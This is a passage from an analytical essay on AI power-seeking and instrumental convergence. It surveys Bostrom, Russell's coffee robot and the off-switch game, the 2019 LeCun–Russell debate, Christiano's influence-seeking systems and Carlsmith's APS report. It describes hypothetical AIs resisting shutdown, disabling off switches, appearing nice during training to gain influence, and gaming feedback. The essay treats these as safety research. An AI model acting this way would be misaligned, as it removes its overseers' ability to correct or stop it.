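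*Superintelligence* discusses ways to limit what an AI can do, such as isolating it from the internet or running it on slow hardware. But Bostrom recommends treating physical confinement only as an extra precaution. An AI might persuade people to release it, and one too limited to be dangerous would not be very useful either. Two chapters, more than 40 of the book's roughly 260 pages, cover how to give a machine values and how to choose them. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* summarizes Bostrom's suggestion as telling the AI to pursue the values people would have asked for if they had been as intelligent as it is. This is close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which has its own section in *Superintelligence*.

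In Bostrom's argument, power-seeking makes the choice of values more urgent. He thinks a superintelligence could resist correction, so its makers have to get its values right in advance.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, of the human kind but greater, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

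This reconstruction leaves out instrumental convergence, but the objection applies most directly to that thesis. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to step back from the game and realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to widen its view like a general should also be able to consider whether winning at Go is worthwhile.

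Müller and Cannon illustrate the point by listing thoughts that might occur to an imaginary Go machine called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, the machine can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it could reach the first conclusion but not the second.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine can consider every thought on the list, but it rejects the ethical ones because they are false by its only standard, the number of games it wins. Greater intelligence should make it less likely to accept something false, just as it makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. A paperclip maximiser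 would normally refuse to switch to protecting ecosystems, much as Omohundro's book-loving system would refuse to become a book-burner.

A machine might still change its goal under pressure. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless a paperclip-maximizing machine adopts conservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees because the deal leaves more paperclips in existence.

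The reply answers the charge that the argument uses two notions of intelligence. A machine needs a broad understanding of the world to know about its off-switch, but it can have that understanding without caring about anything new. The reply is less convincing about whether a real machine would have one fixed goal and judge everything else by it. Häggström had answered a biologist's similar question by saying that a machine that abandoned paperclips for something worthier never had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

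Häggström thinks moral reflection would make a superintelligence abandon such a goal only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if they are true, humanity might not be safe. If the true morality called for as much pleasure as possible from every kilogram of matter, a machine that obeyed it would have reason to replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

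Müller and Cannon accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly, so the dispute is narrower than it first looks.

### Machines that nobody programmed

Both sides of that exchange discuss machines that start with a definite goal, usually one their makers chose. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), describe AI differently in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that companies grow modern AI systems instead of crafting them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell what the system's goals are by examining those numbers.

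The book keeps both of Bostrom's theses in substance but gives a different reason for expecting bad goals. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser does what its makers told it to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that makers could reward exactly the behaviour they wanted and still end up with a machine with different goals. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no calories.

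This argument tries to show that bad goals are likely, which the orthogonality thesis never did, but it relies heavily on an analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares are also much more confident than Bostrom was in 2014. They expect everyone to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they want governments to stop the work.

Some reviewers who take the risk seriously thought the case was overstated. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution, because evolution wasn't directed at producing any particular kind of mind, whereas developers can test a system and retrain it. He also argued that a machine's goals could be imperfect without being catastrophic. Clara Collier, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought that the argument depended on a sudden leap in AI capabilities and that the book did too little to defend that assumption.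 If progress is gradual, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods that work on systems too weak to take over may fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and that nobody could then try again.

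## The coffee-fetching robot and the dispute over a will to dominate

Much of the public argument about instrumental convergence has been about a robot that fetches coffee. The example comes from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook long before he wrote *Human Compatible*. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it has no feelings about death.

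Russell has also made the argument without the coffee example. At a panel discussion in June 2015, he warned that a superintelligent computer could avoid being shut down by its creators, according to CIO's *The Terminator question*. His undated slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, repeat Omohundro's points about survival, fixed goals and resources, using the examples of calculating pi, making paper clips and curing cancer. He adds that the argument requires only competent decision-making, not spontaneous malevolence.

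The robot appears in June 2016, in Russell's Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. He writes that a machine's wish to survive follows from its having a purpose, and is neither innate nor put in by people. A robot sent only to fetch coffee would therefore have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might get in its way. The familiar wording, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", comes from a paper that Russell and three colleagues posted that November. In 2017 he used the line in *Vanity Fair* against Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and by 2019 it was part of the case in *Human Compatible* for designing AI differently. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called the book "a bizarrely normal, respectable book", given how strange some of its ideas are, and the everyday coffee example probably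 contributes to that impression.

The line condenses Omohundro's argument for self-protection and shows why the argument needs no survival instinct. But it doesn't address scale, since a robot that has to fetch one cup of coffee has little use for a bank account or a second body. It also doesn't show that the robot would harm people. To stay on, the robot might only need to keep its battery charged and avoid falling on the stairs, or ask the person at the switch to wait. Killing that person would make sense only under the same extra assumptions that would lead Omohundro's chess robot to kill its roboticist. Russell's 2016 article goes from the off switch to extermination in one sentence, although extermination is a far stronger claim.

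### A machine that is sure of its objective

Russell traces the problem to what he calls the standard model, in which engineers write down an objective and the machine pursues it as if it were complete and correct. He set this out in a podcast debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). He said that economics, control theory and statistics also take the preferences or the cost function as given. He accepted some of the blame, because the first three editions of his textbook had taught AI that way.

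Russell argues that giving the machine more goals doesn't solve the problem, because any number of goals still adds up to a single ranking of possible futures. Someone could list a thousand things that people care about and forget the colour of the sky, because nobody is currently proposing to change it. A powerful optimiser will often push something missing from the list to an extreme if that yields slightly more of what is on the list.

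The coffee robot is a simple example of this fault. It is certain that only coffee matters, so it treats a person reaching for its off switch as an obstacle. If it thought it might have misunderstood the errand, it could take the person's action as evidence that it was about to do something wrong. Russell's 2016 article therefore proposed three principles. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out unsure what they are, and it learns about them by watching people's choices.

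### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, the paper Russell co-wrote, turn the idea into a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering some action, which would be worth an amount *U* to the human. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
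- It can tell the human what it plans and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows *U*. If she is rational, she lets the robot proceed only when the action would benefit her.

Suppose a household robot is about to clear old papers off a desk. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner would be glad, making the action worth +10, and a 40% chance that she still needs the papers, making it worth −10.

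| Robot's choice | Owner would be glad (probability 0.6) | Owner needs the papers (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is worth 6, which is 4 more than the best alternative. The extra 4 is the expected loss that the owner's veto prevents (0.4 × 10). If the human is rational, the gain from waiting is

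Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

and it can never be negative. Free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average, and here the human's choice is the information. The robot keeps its off switch for the sake of its own goal.

Now suppose the robot is sure that clearing the desk is worth +10. Acting at once and asking first both yield 10, so asking gains nothing. If there is even a 1% chance that the owner will press the switch by mistake, asking is worth only 9.9, and the robot does better by bypassing her. A robot that is certain of its objective therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even when the objective is its owner's good.

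Human error also matters when the robot is unsure. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong about the papers. If the robot learned enough to be 95% sure, it would defer only to an owner who made mistakes less than 5% of the time. This is awkward for Russell's proposal, because under his third principle the machine keeps learning, and the better it predicts what people want, the less reason it has to let them overrule it.

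Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people are more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets an action of value *U* go ahead, and π′ is how steeply this probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices closely reflect what is good for her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were random. When the second term is larger, the robot stops deferring to her.

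A robot should sometimes keep a person from switching it off. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Most people would agree, but a machine far more capable than any adult might apply the same reasoning to adults.

Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Such a robot can't tell which actions are worth suggesting, and the loss grows with the number of possible actions. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

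The model covers a single decision, in which the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information. The paper acknowledges that a robot with another source might disable the switch, get the information it needed and then decide for itself. Later papers have revised the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats it as a game in which nature first picks the value of the action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that this makes the setting artificial. In the 2025 version, the human sends the robot a message and has no incentive to lie.

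All of these results depend on a robot that already wants what the human wants. Uncertainty alone wouldn't be enough, because a robot that wanted coffee for its own sake, and was unsure only about where to find it, would learn nothing relevant to its goal from a person trying to switch it off. So the game shows how a well-meaning machine could remain correctable while it works out what people value, but it doesn't show how engineers would make a machine well-meaning in that sense. Russell told Pinker that his own approach could also fail. For example, people's preferences change, and a machine might satisfy them by changing what people want.

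### The case from evolution

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argue that people expect intelligent machines to seize control because intelligence and social dominance went together in the history of primates. But they see intelligence as an adaptation like horns or sharp claws. Horns help an animal win fights but don't make it want to rule, and LeCun and Zador think the same is true of intelligence. They say that animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured those that had them. AI systems never went through natural selection, so, on this argument, their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

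LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants form close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight one another over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that the wish to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

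Pinker had argued along the same lines in the *Popular Science* article *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that being smart is different from wanting something. Jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that the planes will swoop down and carry off cattle. In his view, human brains combine reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because they evolved through competition. A designed system could just as well resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

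This is a good reply to anyone who infers hostility from intelligence alone. The comparisons Pinker has in mind, with conquistadors or the people who wiped out the dodo, do involve creatures that evolved to compete. Writers on AI risk have sometimes invited this reply. Russell's 2016 article, for example, opens by imagining that gorillas had created humans and come to regret it.

This argument is much weaker as a reply to Russell's coffee robot, which doesn't want to rule anyone. Pinker accepts Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence, and regards the orthogonality thesis as a fancy name for it. But if intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve one that the machine is more likely to reach if it stays on. LeCun and Zador's article describes the idea that an intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive as a science fiction trope, and doesn't discuss survival as a means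 to another goal.

In the 2020 debate, Pinker called the coffee-robot argument fallacious. He said that his iPhone takes no steps to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run out, and that a honeybee dies when it stings because natural selection shaped it to protect the colony rather than itself. The phone is weak evidence against the argument because it doesn't plan. The bee does show that an agent's death can serve its goal, but the instrumental argument predicts that too, as with the medical system that would let a better system replace it. The bee refutes the claim that every intelligent system must put its own survival first, but the coffee-robot argument doesn't depend on a claim that strong.

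### The exchange of October 2019

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and an argument broke out in the comments. A reader later copied it out under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The exchange is unusual because leading AI researchers answered one another directly and briefly on this point.

A commenter named Elliot Olds first put the instrumental argument to LeCun, using the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Russell then gave a formal version using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. His agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's best plan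 includes pressing the button. Russell said that nobody could dispute this because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

If the human would switch the agent off with probability *q*, the agent gets its coffee with probability 1 − *q* when it leaves the human alone and with probability 1 when it presses the button that disables the human. It therefore does better by pressing the button whenever *q* is above zero. But this assumes that pressing the button has no drawbacks. If pressing it reduced the coffee's value by a fraction *c*, through delay or the risk of a fight, the agent would press only when *q* was greater than *c*. The example shows that a machine needs no hatred or love of power to attack someone, but it doesn't show how often a real machine would face such a choice.

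LeCun replied that he understood the argument perfectly well. He had reason to insist on this, because Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained it to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun thought the argument mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

LeCun argued that once the robot has brought the coffee, its interest in survival disappears and people can turn it off. This is true of a single errand, but it doesn't help before the coffee arrives, and it doesn't apply to the stock-market machine, whose work is never done. He also said that competent designers would put safeguards into the objective and keep a way of adding more, just as education and law add to the drives people are born with. If these failed, people could still attack the machine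 physically, much as a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. They could also build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He thought the second machine would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Zador objected to the word "optimal" because he thought killing everyone would almost never be the robot's best plan. Unless the robot were all-powerful, killing people would be risky, because the survivors would retaliate or would have built robots to protect them. If it were all-powerful, it would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch.

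Russell answered that it was the best plan in the problem as he had defined it, and added that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to prevent. The second point is more important because Zador had argued well against the murderous robot, but his alternative was a machine that had escaped human control without hurting anyone. The horror-film version of the coffee example had made that outcome easy to overlook.

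LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would leave out the brakes. He also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, because otherwise unsociable animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another. Orangutans are doubtful evidence for this. An animal that finds its food alone gains little from dominating its neighbours, so the instrumental argument doesn't imply that it will try.

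The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values. Russell said that people do so all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point. The company must have changed the objective because it was the wrong one, which meant that a capable firm had put a bad objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing unusual in this, because side effects had appeared and people had dealt with them.

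Both were right about Facebook, where clever people deployed a bad objective and later replaced it. But the ranking software could not anticipate that people might change its objective, or act to stop them. The coffee robot can do both, so Facebook's success is weak evidence that people could correct a machine of that kind.

LeCun had also claimed that threats to humanity's existence have to be explicitly designed. Russell's counterexample was climate change, which many regard as an existential threat and which nobody designed. He said fossil-fuel companies were maximising a fixed objective and had, in effect, outwitted everyone else. When he repeated the example to Pinker the next year, Pinker offered the simpler explanation that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

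### What each side gave up

The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, tried to summarise the disagreement during the debate. He thought the two sides disagreed about whether people could handle machines whose objectives were slightly wrong. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people could, and that Russell was not. Bengio also worried that a greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous AI even if safe designs existed, a risk the others had hardly mentioned.

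Zador agreed with much of the summary and accepted that value alignment was important and unsolved. Bengio conceded to LeCun that people have far more control over machines than over each other, because they can design and train a machine's objective. LeCun conceded that good objectives are hard to design and that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. He concluded that objectives must be open to change, and that people must change them whenever bad effects appear. Russell conceded the least, though he said it was fortunate that Facebook had been able to reset its system.

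LeCun ended with what he took to be the remaining disagreement, the risk of accidentally building very powerful systems with "badly-designed and (somehow) un-modifiable objectives". By writing "somehow", he passed over the point of the coffee example, which is that a machine with a fixed objective has its own reason to resist any change to it, as Omohundro argued. LeCun's plan of correcting machines when they misbehave works if they allow it or are too weak to prevent it. His remarks about physical attack and police machines are a kind of answer, since people might force a correction, but he assumed that people or their machines would win.

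LeCun was also calm because, he said, essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without referring to that objective. Machines that could devise new strategies existed only in games and simple simulations. This was a reasonable description of AI in 2019, but companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks on real computers. That doesn't settle whether those agents pursue anything like a fixed objective, and LeCun's distinction between being trained on an objective and having one is still useful for that question.

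In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, thought the discussion might confuse a newcomer. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio and found some good points on the other side, but he thought nobody had noticed that they should be arguing about a probability. Given what people believe about the world and about the objectives a machine might have, how likely is it that seeking power is the best plan, or that a machine learns to seek it? Russell had shown that the probability isn't zero in one small example, and Zador had guessed that it was close to zero for killing everyone.

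### Pinker, the Munk debate and after

In his 2020 debate with Russell, Pinker mostly discussed machines with bad goals. He had called these scenarios "self-refuting" in 2018 because he thought they required people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the planet without testing it. They also required an AI that could rewire brains but couldn't understand a simple request. He granted that a "super-optimizer" with a single goal would be a menace, but thought it would be plainly unintelligent, since weighing goals against each other is part of intelligence.

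Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as people would wish. He argued that this definition rules out the problem but leaves open how to build such a machine. He also didn't trust testing to solve this. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a flaw in the multiplication circuit. Testing a machine more capable than its makers would mean anticipating everything it might do in the world.

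Thorstad offers some evidence for Pinker's view. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It suggested sensible strategies, and when he asked about giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario from *Human Compatible*, it refused and explained why. This counts against the idea that an advanced machine must take instructions absurdly literally. But GPT-4o was only answering questions, and a model can give the right answer and still act differently when it has a task to finish.

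Russell and Pinker were closer on the size of the risk than their tone suggested. Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings and, if necessary, strict limits on further work. But he thought people would take those precautions only if someone described the danger. Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of the AI community. He worried more that talented people were working on imaginary risks instead of climate change or pandemics. Russell also said he knew of no serious thinker who thought the danger came from a will to dominate.

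In June 2023 Bengio, no longer a moderator, joined the physicist Max Tegmark in arguing at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, that AI poses a threat to humanity's existence. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. A later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, was partly about what kind of argument the sceptics had used. One commenter, writing from memory, said Mitchell had dismissed the risk as "ungrounded speculation" because earlier fears about technology had proved overblown. That argument is quite different from the one about horns. A record of false alarms is a reason to start out doubtful, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the reasoning about the off switch.

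LeCun kept to the argument from evolution. CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous* quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate". If the smartest people wanted to dominate others, he said, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. This is a fair point about people, but it doesn't bear on a machine that tries to stay on so it can finish an errand. LeCun had shown in 2019 that he understood this distinction.

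LeCun and Zador's reassurance rested on the fact that machines had not been through natural selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think that AI able to evolve might be dangerous long before it reached human level. If AI systems copied themselves with variations, and the copies that avoided deletion left more copies, selection could give them something like a survival instinct, which Russell's argument does not require. The evolutionary case against worry therefore holds only while people choose which systems to keep and copy.

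### The dispute without the instinct

Russell agrees with LeCun and Pinker that machines have no innate wish to survive or to rule. LeCun accepts that a badly designed machine could resist shutdown for instrumental reasons, and Pinker accepts that a super-optimizer would be a menace. The two sides disagree about whether anyone would build such machines and whether people could correct them in time.

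Russell's answer to LeCun, that designers will always leave something off the list, is strongest against a designer who tries to write down everything people value. LeCun's brakes may need only one reliable term that keeps the machine from interfering with its off switch, so that people can fix the other mistakes later. But that term is harder to write than it sounds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a 2015 attempt by Nate Soares and others to add one to an arbitrary goal. At best, it made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. A car's brakes don't have this problem because a car has no goal that braking would frustrate.

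LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are weak compared with built-in ones. This is partly a question for experiment, and researchers have since run shutdown tests on language models. It can't be settled by definition, because an agent's other goals can outweigh an instrumental reason, as in Thorstad's example of the bank he would not rob.

They also disagree about whether there will be time to correct mistakes. LeCun expects mistakes with AI to resemble those with early jetliners, which sometimes lost their wings until engineers learned how to prevent it. In his last comment in the 2019 thread, Bengio said such corrections had worked because the agents involved were weak, so the damage was local. He argued that more powerful agents can more easily exploit a flaw in their objectives, and that each flaw then does more damage and leaves less time to react. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar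 worry about the first system strong enough to take over.

LeCun and Bengio still disagreed in February 2026, but now about whether AI should have goals at all. According to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), Bengio told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them drives and desires that bias them dangerously. LeCun argued the opposite, consistent with his 2019 view that people can give machines goals and constrain how they pursue them. Bengio's proposal would remove the premise of the coffee argument, since a system without a goal has no reason to protect itself. But such a system couldn't fetch coffee, so people who wanted that done would still need a way to make an agent that lets them turn it off.

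## Carlsmith's report and the shift away from wrong values

Russell and LeCun disagreed about whether people could correct a machine with a flawed objective. Ten years earlier, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky had argued that a very small flaw could ruin everything. His essay is the strongest version of the wrong-values account. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them.

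Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with every human value except this one might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done either. Both minds have nearly all human values, but he thinks either would produce a future not worth having.

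Yudkowsky argues that such a clever mind would not notice a mistake, because it would not be making one. Evolution turned the useful habit of trying new things into a human desire for novelty for its own sake. But most possible agents that maximise something would explore only until they had found a good option, and would then repeat it.

He also answers readers who are happy to leave the future to minds unlike their own. He has no objection to a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine. But the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't have it. If no agent with that value influences the future, he expects the universe to end up covered in paperclips.

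This is a better argument than the story of King Midas because it doesn't depend on anyone making a foolish wish. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky adds that an AI built to do the right thing without further human advice would need a large amount of information about what is right. Its makers could easily leave some of it out.

### The trouble with small differences

No two people have exactly the same values either, so if any difference in values were enough for catastrophe, a future run by any one person would be catastrophic for everyone else. In a comment thread on the essay, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader points out that because people vary so much, a future built on human morals might still horrify him, though he would prefer it to paperclips.

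Yudkowsky can reply that only some differences are fatal, since he says not every omission would destroy all value. But the essay gives no general test for telling fatal differences from harmless ones, such as caring slightly too much about green tea, as Thorstad's machine does. Every real system will differ from its makers in some way, so the account is little help in identifying which systems are dangerous.

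Another commenter in the same thread agreed that a badly chosen goal would probably lead to a dull universe if an agent pursued it relentlessly. But he thought an agent could do that only if it gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else. This seems right, and it means that much of the danger comes from power, since a paperclip maximiser would be catastrophic with a galaxy's resources but could do little harm with a few spools of wire.

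### Christiano's influence-seekers

*What failure looks like* (2019), a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, contains both ideas. Christiano doubted that catastrophe would come from a malicious AI that surprised its creators and quickly gained a decisive lead over humanity. He described two slower failures that might happen together.

Christiano's first story starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. AI would widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. Companies would increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would create a false sense of security. People would fix the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated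 for them to understand. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The wrong values in this story are things like profit and reported satisfaction, and none of the AI systems has to seek power.

The second failure comes from the way training works. Machine learning searches through many policies, the rules by which a system picks its actions, and keeps those that do well on a training objective. If the search finds a system that understands the world and wants influence, that system will do well in training, because good performance is how it gets influence. Its score won't distinguish it from a system that wants what its makers want. If the makers then favour systems that seem nice, the best way for a system to gain influence is to seem nice.

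Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might be doing roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to gain from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and less likely but possible that it would appear almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it.

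Influence-seeking systems would at first be useful and look harmless. Some might fail visibly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. The danger would become serious once society depended on these systems too heavily to recover if many failed together. The systems would then have less reason to behave well. In a war or a natural disaster, a few might stop doing their jobs, worsening the crisis and causing others to fail. The failure could also happen quietly. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignored it.

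This second story is a step towards the power-seeking account, because people can see why a system is dangerous without knowing which human value it lacks. It also requires less reasoning by the machine than Omohundro's story, in which a chess robot works out that it needs resources. Christiano includes any pattern that tends to expand its own influence, such as a company obsessed with growth.

### The systems in Carlsmith's report

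Carlsmith's whole report was about power-seeking. He announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where a commenter welcomed the focus and thought "power-seeking" was a clearer term than "influence-seeking".

Carlsmith wanted to set out a complete argument that there is a risk of AI catastrophe by 2070 and put a probability on every premise. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were true. He relied less than some earlier writers on very rapid progress, self-improvement or a single dominant AI, and he tried not to assume that an AI maximises a utility function.

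The argument is about systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, hacking, strategy or persuasion. It needn't be better at everything.
- Agentic planning. It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The Go program AlphaGo does this and a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify just by writing it.
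- Strategic awareness. The model it plans with is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power. For instance, it could predict the effects of resisting shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could. AlphaGo fails here, because its model covers only the Go board.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Ordinary chess programs aren't APS systems, so the definition avoids the complaint that they don't rob banks. An APS system can also be made of parts that are not agents themselves. For example, a company might automate its chief executive's job by having one program suggest plans, another predict their effect on earnings, and a third predict whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical. Together, the programs would plan strategically even though none of them was trying to raise earnings.

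He gives three reasons why people might build APS systems. They would be useful, they might be the most efficient way to automate some tasks, and their abilities might develop unintentionally as systems became more sophisticated. He considers usefulness the most important reason, and says he would be substantially reassured if planning and strategic awareness turned out to be unnecessary for the work people want done. He is cautious about predicting this because people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

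### Asking for less than shared values

Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to one giving a bad presentation.

A fully aligned system would not behave this way on any physically possible input, while a practically aligned system avoids doing so on the inputs it actually receives. Practical alignment is what matters in the end, although Carlsmith considers it a warning sign if a system is safe only because certain circumstances never arise. Neither standard requires a system to share its designer's values, since it could shut down or ask for guidance when it met a situation it wasn't designed for.

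Carlsmith needs even less for his argument. He calls a system PS-aligned if it doesn't seek power in unintended ways. A system with quite bad objectives could still be PS-aligned. For example, the electrical-grid AI that neglects town B would be PS-aligned if it let engineers take it offline.

The lower standard rests on a contrast between passive and active harm. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it up. A power-seeking system would work to defeat the people trying to stop it. A system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't fight to keep that power, so people have a much better chance of noticing the problem and correcting it.

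Engineers have a more modest task under Carlsmith's argument than under Yudkowsky's, but they still have to ensure that a capable planner never finds it worthwhile to take power, which may be very hard.

In Carlsmith's argument, wrong values are still the reason a system would seek power. He gives two main reasons to expect flawed objectives. The first is that designers train on something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, a robot hand trained on people's feedback about how well it grasped an object learned to move so that it looked as if it was grasping. The second is that a system can learn the wrong objective from the right feedback. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, a system might learn to look for green arrows, and then go to the wrong place in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

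Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence holds that if an APS system plans in pursuit of flawed objectives, one should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs. To the objection that most people aren't especially power-hungry, Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. For example, few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

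The cheque example shows only that people will take power when it is easy to get. The argument depends on their also being willing to take it from someone else, and Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is a better test of that. Carlsmith does mention ethics among the things that restrain people, and he lists this step of the argument among those where his concepts are most likely to mislead. He returned to it in 2025 with a closer analysis of an AI's incentives.

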